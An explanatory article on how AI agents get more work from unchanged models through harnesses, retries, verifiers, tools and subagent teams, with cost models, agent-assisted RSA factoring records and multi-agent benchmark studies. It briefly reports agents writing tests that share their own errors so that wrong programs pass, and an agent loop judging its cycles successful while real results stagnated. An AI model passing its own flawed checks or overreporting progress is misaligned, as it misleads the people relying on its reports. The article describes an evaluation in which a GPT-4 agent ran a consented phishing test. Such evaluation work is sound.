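# AI systems that increase their own output without improving their underlying models

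## What does it mean to produce more with the same model?

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it writes, and returns the results to it. Such a system can produce more without a better model by running longer, running many copies at once, dividing the work, and using tools. People easily mistake this growth in output for a machine making itself more intelligent.

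Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave language models 17 programming tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. Each model first wrote its programs in a single response, without running them. In a second condition, the same model worked as an agent that could run code, write tests, read the errors and repair the program before submitting it. A hidden evaluator compared each submission with a reference solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, got 32.9% of its programs right in a single response and 65.9% as an agent. On one task, simulating the motion of an elastic bar, it went from zero successes in five attempts to five in five.

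DeepSeek V4 Flash was not retrained between the two conditions. The simple agent did not always help, though. Across six models and 17 tasks, it beat the single answer in 41 of 102 model-task pairings and did worse in 12. *LLMLOOP* (2026) reported a smaller gain, from 71.65% without feedback to 80.85% with repeated compiling and testing, on 164 Java problems, many of which the model could already solve.

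### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained language model itself, and its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. The weights stay the same whether the model is answering a single question or taking the hundredth step of an agent's run. The model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. Hamdi and colleagues list DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $11 and $55.

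The harness is everything around the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) include the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, how tool results are returned, and how the software trims a conversation that has grown too long. Many papers use the word "scaffold" instead, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

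Tools are programs such as a search function, a file editor or a command line. The model can only write text, so when it "runs a test" it writes a command and the harness executes it. The harness also handles memory, because the model retains nothing between calls. The harness has to store what has happened and send it again, or keep notes in a file for the model to reread.

The last part is the verifier, which determines whether a result is good. It can be a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, another model, or a person. The verifier an agent has while it works may differ from the one that evaluates its final result.

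Most of this can be simple. The harness that doubled DeepSeek's score offers two actions, running Python code and submitting. It rejects any submission until the model has run code and the latest run has finished without an error. It stops the agent after two million tokens, 200 rounds or two hours.

### One bug, step by step

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The bug is invented, but the loop below follows the one in *HAFixAgent* (2025), a system for repairing programs.

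1. **Read the state.** The harness sends the model the bug report, a description of the tools and the history of the run, which is still empty.
2. **Plan.** The model writes a line of reasoning: reproduce the crash before changing anything.
3. **Act.** It writes a command that calls the function with an empty list. The harness picks the command out of the text and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage.
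4. **Observe.** The harness collects the error message, a division by zero, and adds it to the history.
5. **Repeat or stop.** The model reads the longer history, edits the function to return zero and runs the project's tests. One fails, because other code expects a clear error message instead of a zero. The next edit satisfies that test too, and the agent stops. Had the tests kept failing, a limit on steps, cost or time would have ended the run.

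The failing test revealed a fact that was in neither the weights nor the bug report. A single answer, written without the test result, would have relied on a guess.

Each round of the loop is more expensive than the last because the model rereads the growing history. If the instructions and tool descriptions take 5,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, the model reads 290,000 tokens over twenty rounds and 980,000 over forty, so doubling the length of the run more than triples the reading. Providers give discounts for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the added expense but doesn't eliminate it.

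### Which part changes

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of how agents improve, write an agent as

$$A^{(k)} = (M^{(k)}, H^{(k)}; E^{(k)})$$

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent works, and k the version number of the system. The environment includes the tasks themselves, the state of the files or websites the agent acts on, and the rules for acting on them. The semicolon separates what belongs to the agent from what surrounds it.

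The notation is simple, but it makes it easy to ask what somebody has actually changed.

| Change | Part it touches |
|---|---|
| The agent repairs a bug in the program it is writing | Only the work in hand; the next run starts from the same M and H |
| A company runs 100 copies of the agent instead of one | None; every copy has the same M and H |
| An engineer adds a search tool, a longer time limit, or permission to start subagents (agents that take on part of the task) | H |
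| A team gives the agent a tidier body of code to work in | E |
| A developer trains the model further or replaces it with a successor | M |

Only the bottom row alters the weights. "Output scaling" is a plain label for raising output by any of the other routes.

People misread the top row most often, because an agent that corrects its program five times looks as if it is learning. It does use its mistakes within the run, but Liu and colleagues count the agent itself as improved only if the revision also changes something later runs can reuse, such as the weights or a saved tool. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) further requires a system to improve its own ability to make improvements.

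### Activity, output and value

"Producing more" can mean at least three things, and studies of agents measure different ones. Activity is whatever agents generate, such as tokens, lines of code, attempts, and messages. Output is the amount of finished work per unit of time that passes the relevant check. Economic value is what that work is worth to someone, minus the cost of making and checking it.

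Activity can be a misleading measure of productivity. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of agents on software problems, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run of the same model in the same harness, so counting tokens would have scored the failures higher. Hamdi and colleagues saw an extreme case with the model Kimi K3, which solved one task in all five attempts that allowed only a single response. In OpenHands, a fuller harness with a web browser and planning tools, it used up its entire token budget five times on the same task and never submitted a program.

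Counting finished work is better, but the count depends on who decides that the work is finished. Of the 926 programs that Hamdi and colleagues received from agent runs, 249 were wrong, and many of those had passed the agent's own tests. In 28.5% of the wrong submissions, the tests contained the same mistaken assumption or error as the program. Kimi K3, for instance, misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the evaluator's five checks.

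The same gap can persist over a long deployment. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in repeated cycles and judged its own progress. Every evaluated cycle passed, but the real-world results stagnated. The pattern reversed once a separate process judged the cycles by those results. This was only one deployment, but in the paper's controlled tests, a judge that saw only the agent's transcript also accepted a good deal of work that had achieved nothing.

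Value is harder to measure than output. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 7,524 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. This is a much closer measure of output than a count of lines, because a person or a process accepted every change. But it only measures the labour a change would have taken, and a change that would take an engineer 24 hours may still be one that nobody needed.

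The same output can also be less valuable if it costs more to produce. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so a buyer using the second harness pays for twice as many tokens per solved problem.

### From AutoGPT to day-long tasks

Letting a model prompt itself caught on in the spring of 2023. On March 30, Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT had the model break it into sub-tasks, work through them and decide what to do next. The model had web access and could write to files. AutoGPT became hugely popular within weeks, but it mostly stalled. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023), written that June, describes it getting stuck in loops and failing to detect when it had gone off task.

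More careful tests found much the same. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a model. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one run, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain the login of a student who had consented to a simulated phishing attack. The agent took more than a hundred actions. Near the start, it researched a different person with the same name, and it later based its phishing email on that research.

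These agents already used the loop described above, in which the model thinks, acts, reads the result and repeats. They could also run code and delegate to subagents, but their models weren't reliable enough to get through a hundred turns. If each step has a 95% chance of going right and no mistake is repaired, all hundred steps go right about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is a crude simplification, but it illustrates how a modest improvement in the model can let an agent finish a task on which it would otherwise stall.

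By late 2026 agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Joel Becker of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, put Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, at about four minutes in a talk that AI Engineer summarised. (Both figures are human working time, not the time the agent runs.)

Better models account for most of the change, and the clearest evidence comes from comparisons that use the same harness with different models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that one software-repair harness's score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. On the harder problems of *LoopsBench* (2026), the scores of OpenAI's models in Codex rose from 3.57% with GPT-4o to 21.43% with GPT-5.5.

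Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that it can matter more than the choice of model, and cites Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 68% in a harness for software repair but 34% in a general-purpose one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7's scores on general-assistant tasks differed by up to 28 points across three harnesses. That gap excludes runs affected by a software defect and shrinks to 14 points when they are included. The weakest harness also had a different set of tools from the other two.

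Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness again, a control that most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard software problems, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as repeating the run, 13% of tasks at the median. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 problems in all three harnesses, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15. METR (2026) likewise found that two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, were not clearly better than its own default ones.

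These results are compatible if harnesses have steeply diminishing returns. Going from no harness to a minimal one roughly doubled DeepSeek's score, and a badly matched harness can halve a model's performance. Switching between two competent coding harnesses usually makes little difference, although Liu and Han found exceptions, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another.

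Weaker models may have more to gain from a better harness, but the gain can take many more tokens. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that a harness for long tasks raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score on a mine-sweeping game from 0.04 to 0.59, while its token use rose from 6 million to 97 million. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.958 on the same game without the new harness, using 8.8 million tokens.

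## How does an unchanged model get more work done?

A model with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities to what comes next every time it processes the same text. To get a better result, a harness has to change the text, sample again from the same probabilities, or hand part of the job to an ordinary program. Each of these methods uses resources, and each stops being worthwhile at some point.

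### Longer reasoning and longer runs

The simplest thing to add to the text is the model's own reasoning. In a survey of agent research, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each turn of an agent into a thought and an action:

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t) \cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here h is the history of the run up to turn t, z is the reasoning the model writes, and a is the action it then takes. Reasoning helps because the last factor, the probability of an action, depends on what the model has written. A model that has written out three possible causes of a crash therefore chooses its next command from different probabilities than one that has written nothing. Some harnesses extend this with methods such as Tree of Thoughts, in which the model writes several partial lines of reasoning, an evaluator scores them, and the harness continues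 the most promising ones.

Reasoning is priced like any other text. At the rates given earlier, 100,000 tokens of it cost $5.50 with GPT-6 Astra and less than three cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Reasoning stops helping when the model lacks a fact it needs, such as the one the failing test revealed in the empty-list example. When a system searches over lines of reasoning and its evaluator overrates a bad idea, a longer search is more likely to find that idea.

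A model that acts for longer gathers new facts but also has more chances to go wrong. As in the earlier hundred-step calculation, if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For twenty steps, that chance is 36% when each step has a 95% chance of success, and 82% when each has a 99% chance.

That sum assumes nobody notices a mistake. Suppose instead that a check catches a share c of the failed steps and the agent gets one more try at each failure it catches. The reliability of a step becomes

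$$q = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

With p at 95% and a check that catches 80% of failures, q is 98.8%, and the twenty-step task succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. Unlimited retries raise this only to 81%, because the errors that remain are the ones the check missed. Catching 95% of failures, with a single retry, raises it to 91%, so once an agent can retry at all, improving the check helps more than allowing more retries.

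Correlated errors ruin fewer runs of a chain than independent errors do, because they fall in the same runs. If an agent misunderstands the task in 5% of its runs and gets every step wrong in those runs, but makes no mistakes in the others, each step succeeds 95% of the time on average and 95% of runs finish correctly. With independent errors at the same rate, only 36% would. But correlated errors are harder to repair, because the agent's own checks often share its misunderstanding, as in the tests by Hamdi and colleagues. As a result, c can drop towards zero in the runs where the errors occur.

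### Repair after feedback

Early methods for repairing a model's answers used no outside evidence. In Self-Refine, described in Liu and colleagues' survey of how agents improve, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. Later methods added outside evidence, such as search engine results and code execution in CRITIC, or the results of running the model's program in Self-Debugging. Liu and colleagues conclude that what an agent can repair depends on where the evidence comes from and how good it is, and that self-correction without outside evidence can fail or make results worse.

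It is easy to see how revision could do harm. Say a model answers correctly with probability p. On rereading its work it turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability b, and spoils a right one with probability a. After the revision, the share of correct answers is

$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and revising its answers ruins 15% of the correct ones and fixes 20% of the wrong ones. The revision fixes 6% of all answers and ruins 10.5%, so accuracy falls from 70% to 65.5%. At the same rates, a model that started at 40% would gain six points, because it has fewer correct answers to ruin and more wrong ones to fix. A reliable test removes most of this risk, because the agent edits only the answers that fail and so rarely ruins a correct one.

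Outside evidence, such as error messages and test results, has limits. A bare "failed" helps much less than an error message that names the faulty line, and a program can pass every available test and still have a bug that none of them covers. Each round of repair also takes more compute than the last, because the model has to process a longer history of attempts.

### Many attempts, one answer

Harnesses usually have the model pick its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs on different tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

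$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. If a feedback loop repairs errors and raises each attempt's chance to 50%, three attempts reach 87.5%.

This is the chance that a success exists somewhere in the pile. It becomes output only if a verifier can find it. Take a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

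$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If f is 10% and p is 0.3, then 81% of accepted answers are right. On a hard problem with p = 0.01, only 9% are. More attempts raise the chance that some answer is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right, because the number of attempts is not in the formula. A test suite that accepts a few wrong answers can therefore work well on easy problems but be nearly useless on hard ones, where hundreds of attempts are most needed.

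Where no test exists, a common substitute is voting, in which the harness takes the model's most frequent answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always produce the wrong one.

Repeated attempts help less when failures are correlated, because a model that fails a task once may be unable to do it at all. If a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, five attempts solve about 83% of tasks. If it instead has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average is still 30%, but five attempts solve about 49%, and a thousand would never get past 50%.

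An unchanged model can solve more problems if it gets more attempts at each one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. With one attempt per problem, it solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, as judged by the benchmark's own tests, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. The model is now old and its scores are only of historical interest, but the way they rose with more attempts is still instructive. If every attempt had had the same independent 15.9% chance of success on every problem, five attempts would have solved 58%. The model needed 250 attempts to reach 56% because some problems were easy and many were nearly out of reach.

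The 56% also depends on already having tests that show which of the 250 attempts worked. A developer facing a new bug often has no such tests. Brown and colleagues say that more attempts lead directly to better results in fields such as coding and formal proof, where a computer can check the answer.

### What another success costs

Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Going from 1 attempt to 250, about eight doublings, raised the share by 40 percentage points, so each doubling added about five points if the trend was linear throughout. For a set of 100 problems, going from one attempt per problem to two therefore takes 100 extra attempts and solves about five more problems, or 20 extra attempts for each additional problem solved. Going from 125 attempts per problem to 250 takes 12,500 extra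 attempts to solve about five more, or 2,500 for each.

So the curve has no sharp corner where returns stop. It flattens steadily when one plots it against money, and where to quit depends on what a solved problem is worth. The paper's more exact model of the curve is an exponentiated power law, in which the share solved after k attempts is exp(−a·k^−b). A curve of that form through the two published figures reaches about 61% at 500 attempts and 65% at 1,000. (That is an extrapolation, and a few truly impossible problems would lower it.)

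DeepSeek V4 Flash writes nearly 200 tokens for the price of one from GPT-6 Astra, so for a task with a trustworthy automatic check, it can make sense to buy many attempts from the cheaper model. But a better model can be the cheaper way to succeed. In the mine-sweeping comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Qwen 3.7-Plus with less than a tenth of the tokens, even though Qwen had the new harness.

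Costs grow much faster on long tasks. *Agent Economics*, a rough model, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every five hours of task length. At the model's rate of 80 steps per hour, that means each step is about 99.83% reliable. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success, so it doubles with every five hours of task length.

| Task length | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Agent's cost per success | Human's cost |
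|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 57.4% | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | 27.9 | $15,574 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

Nobody measured these numbers, and the five-hour half-life is too pessimistic for the best current models, which often finish day-long tasks. With a half-life of 24 hours, the 16-hour task succeeds 63% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. The success rate still drops sharply with a longer half-life, but the drop comes at longer tasks.

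The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning. If someone can cut the 16-hour task into four 4-hour pieces and check each piece before the next begins, the cost falls from $3,286 to $780, based on the table's figure of $195 per piece. The model is no better and the total amount of work is the same, but each failure destroys less work. This only works if each piece can be checked reliably, which is much easier for a compiler than for a business plan.

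### Tools

Some tasks are unsuited to a language model no matter how much compute it uses. Multiplying two 135-digit numbers by the school method takes 18,225 single-digit products. A model that wrote them all out and got each one right 99.99% of the time would have a 16% chance of making no mistakes, and it would still have to add the products up. With a Python interpreter, the model can write one line of code and get the exact answer in well under a second.

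A tool that searches a million lines of code for a function name, or simulates an elastic bar, replaces a long chain of fallible steps with one that is almost certain to work, so it can improve reliability more than a large amount of extra reasoning.

Adding tools has modest drawbacks. Their descriptions take up space in every call, and a model with dozens of tools has more opportunities to choose the wrong one. The serious failures happen before the tool runs. An interpreter executes whatever code the model writes, so if the model has misread the problem, it gets an exact answer to the wrong question, and the precision may make the mistake harder to spot.

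### Notes, files and subagents

A model's context window is the most text it can read in one call. When the text of a run no longer fits, the harness can drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or have the agent keep notes in a file and start again from those.

Notes save money as well as space. In the earlier example, the model read 980,000 tokens over 40 rounds. If the harness cleared the history every ten rounds and carried forward a 2,000-token note, the model would read only 440,000 tokens over the same number of rounds.

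But the model loses whatever the note leaves out. If the agent fixing the empty-list bug writes "returned an error message for empty lists" without adding that other code depends on that message, it may later remove the message as clutter during the same run and bring back the failure. A false note is worse than a missing one because the model has no memory of the events that would reveal the error. Good harnesses therefore keep the original files, test results and logs so that the agent can check its notes against them.

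An agent can also split a task among subagents that work in parallel. A coordinating agent writes a brief for each part of the task, each subagent starts with its own empty context window, and the coordinator reads only their results. Liu, Wei and colleagues describe a common arrangement with a manager, workers and a critic. Using subagents shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work, and usually increases it, because each subagent has to read its brief and often some of the same files. If ten subagents share four fifths of a job equally and the rest has to be done in order, the job takes 28% of the original time. Adding more subagents could never bring that below 20%.

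The parts must also fit together. If ten pieces each have an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%, the same as for ten steps done in sequence. Whether a team of agents beats a single agent with the same budget depends on the task.

### Two factoring records in sixteen days

In September 2026 two engineers used agents to break the record for the largest RSA number factored, which had stood since 2020. The RSA numbers are challenges that the company RSA Security published in 1991, each the product of two large secret primes. RSA encryption, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on such primes being hard to recover. The previous record-holder had 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reported that factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands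 of machines and a few months.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced on September 3 that he had factored the 862-bit number RSA-260, as Cook noted the same day in *New RSA number factored* (2026). Lu first joked that he had used pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that the factorisation seemingly involved no AI. Lu corrected this in a technical account published on September 9. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and optimise code for graphics processors (GPUs), tune the parameters and organise the computation.

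The algorithm was the general number field sieve, which mathematicians have used for decades. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. For N = 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work because 10² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 9, and 3² is also 9. Their difference, 7, shares a factor with 91, which is 7 × 13.

Nobody can find such a pair by looking when the number has 260 digits. The computation first selects polynomials that make useful numerical relations common, which took 643 GPU-days. It then searches an enormous range for those relations, a step called sieving. This took 3,813 GPU-days and produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. Finally, it solves a system of equations with about 656 million rows to find a combination of relations that makes both sides perfect squares. This took 467 GPU-days.

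The agents worked on CADO-NFS, the same open-source program that the 2020 team had used, and helped move its heaviest parts onto GPUs. The faster program then did the factoring, with no language model doing any of the sieving. Lu estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method. The whole computation would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. If sieving had still cost ten times as much, the total at the same rates would have been about $3.3 million.

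Lu ran the job on spare capacity. It finished about two weeks after the main computation began and used the equivalent of about 350 GPUs running continuously. Machines that would otherwise sit idle cost their owner little beyond electricity and cooling, so a job that can stop and start on scattered hardware can be worth running even if nobody would pay the market price for the computing time.

On September 19, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher working with idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had also used the agent to adapt existing factoring software, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is a little over twice the GPU time of Lu's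 record. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind the 2020 record, had told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, and the step from RSA-260, which has 862 bits, to RSA-896 is about the same size. Weis's code was therefore probably at least as efficient as Lu's, though the comparison is loose because the two may have used different GPUs.

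Factoring suits agents unusually well because its results are easy to check. An agent can time the code to see whether a change made it faster, confirm with a simple calculation that a relation is genuine, and compare its results with known-good ones from CADO-NFS. At the end, anyone can multiply the two primes and compare the product with the challenge number. An agent can therefore try hundreds of optimisations and keep only the ones that work.

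The agents' share of the speed-up is less certain. Neither record included a control in which the same person did the same job unaided. GPUs account for part of the gain, and so does human expertise. Lu chose the target and the method, and had already found a factor of a Mersenne number with more than 25 million digits in 2019.

No one found a better algorithm either. If each additional 33 bits or so triples the computation needed, as Thomé's estimate implies around this size, a tenfold saving makes it possible to factor numbers only about 70 bits longer. Common RSA keys have 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous site that tracks the records, still listed 896 bits as the public record on December 1, 2026, and estimated that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to break. Multiplying the GPU time of Weis's run by that factor gives roughly a trillion GPU-years.

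## When does adding agents help, and when does it hurt?

The earlier calculation for ten subagents assumed that communication added no overhead. Real agents have to describe the work to each other in text, wait for replies and fit the pieces together. On some tasks, this overhead outweighs what the extra agents contribute.

### Who talks to whom

Suppose someone wants a report on whether one company should buy another, and has three agents to write it. The simplest arrangement is for them to work independently. Each agent sees only its own share of the question, and a final step joins the answers. The agents exchange no messages, which saves computation, but they also don't check each other's work. If one agent misreads the target company's revenue, the wrong figure goes straight into the report.

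A coordinator is an additional agent that divides the question among workers, giving one the news coverage, another the regulatory filings and a third the company's operations. Each worker sees its own brief, while the coordinator sees all the results and can send a doubtful one back. Every round requires a message to each worker and a reply from each. If the coordinator misunderstands the task, it misdirects the whole team.

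Agents can also work as peers, reading and challenging each other's findings over several rounds until they agree. This lets any agent catch a mistake, but requires them all to read everything. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten form 45, so the possible exchanges grow much faster than the team. A mixed arrangement has a coordinator but also lets workers message each other. It allows the most checking but needs the most messages, and a worker may get conflicting messages from the coordinator and a colleague.

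Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared all four multi-agent arrangements with a single agent in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of the nine on two more. Each model ran in all five arrangements on each of its benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. The standard teams had three workers, and every arrangement got the same task instructions and tools.

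| Arrangement | Who checks the work | Turns per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent itself | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Peer to peer | Every other agent | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator | The coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Mixed | The coordinator and some peers | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Peer-to-peer teams took 3.6 times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as a single agent and gained about one percentage point. The other teams gained nothing on average, and the independent ones did much worse.

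### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. These are the success rates on each benchmark, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, peer to peer | about 21%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, coordinator |
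| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, coordinator | about 55%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1%, mixed | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, mixed | 17.0%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, peer to peer | about 56%, independent |

The financial questions divide well because one agent can search the filings while another reads the news. PlanCraft tasks are a poor fit for this kind of division. In one task, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only one of the three jobs worth doing.

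*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the journal paper, gives the full results. The researchers also scored each benchmark for complexity, and these two scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why the best team gained 28 points on one and lost 22 on the other.

The researchers tried to hold computation equal, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the settings they list seem to allow teams more. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while a coordinator's three workers could each take three steps in each of up to five rounds, or 45 in all. A single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a coordinated team with nearly the same success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. Any extra computation would favour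 the teams, which makes their losses more convincing but leaves some doubt about how much of the finance gain came from dividing the work.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the 260 results to predict how well a given arrangement will do. In it, the effect of adding agents depends on

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P_{SA}$$

where P is the success rate of a single agent, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is positive when one agent does badly and negative when it does well. It crosses zero at 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents rarely help. An agent that already solves most tasks has few failures left for a team to fix, but the team still pays for all its messages.

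The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, or 15 of them, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Three newer models followed the same pattern on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. (Picking the best of four teams afterwards flatters the teams a little.)

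The threshold's position is quite uncertain, though. The 0.040 estimate has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could move the crossing point from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, which seems right. A team may also fail to help even when a single agent scores low, as on Terminal-Bench.

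The formula as a whole fits modestly, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results that the researchers held back when fitting it. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so all the measurements of how the agents coordinated add about one percentage point. The full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-back configurations, but for each of the three newer models it predicted that the mixed arrangement would be best, and another arrangement did better.

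The preprint's first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513. Adding two more benchmarks lowered the R² and shrank the estimated penalty for using agent teams on tasks with many tools.

Teams of independent agents without checks fail more often than single agents, but nowhere near 17 times as often. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google Research, reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a coordinator, and described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The expanded paper defines these figures as estimates, based on the tokens in the run logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The ratio of actual failure rates is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On the averages above, independent teams failed 63% of tasks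 and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.18.

### Anthropic's research team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports a much more favourable result. In this system, a lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search the web in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test.

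One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index. The single agent searched one company after another and failed. The team found the answers by splitting up the list, which was easy to divide because each company could be searched separately.

In early versions, the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and its vague briefs led to duplicated work. When it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then added rules to the agents' instructions, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

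In Anthropic's usage data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Unless both have the same token budget, comparing them can't separate the effect of the organisation from the effect of doing more work. More work can raise the score without any cooperation, as with the repeated attempts described earlier. Four independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would more than double the score if a perfect check picked out any correct answer.

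Anthropic attributes the success of agent teams mainly to their using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% is therefore a poor estimate of what coordination itself contributes. A buyer may not care why the team does better, especially as working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

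Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent the same number of thinking tokens as a whole team. They tested five kinds of team, using models from three families, on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason properly.

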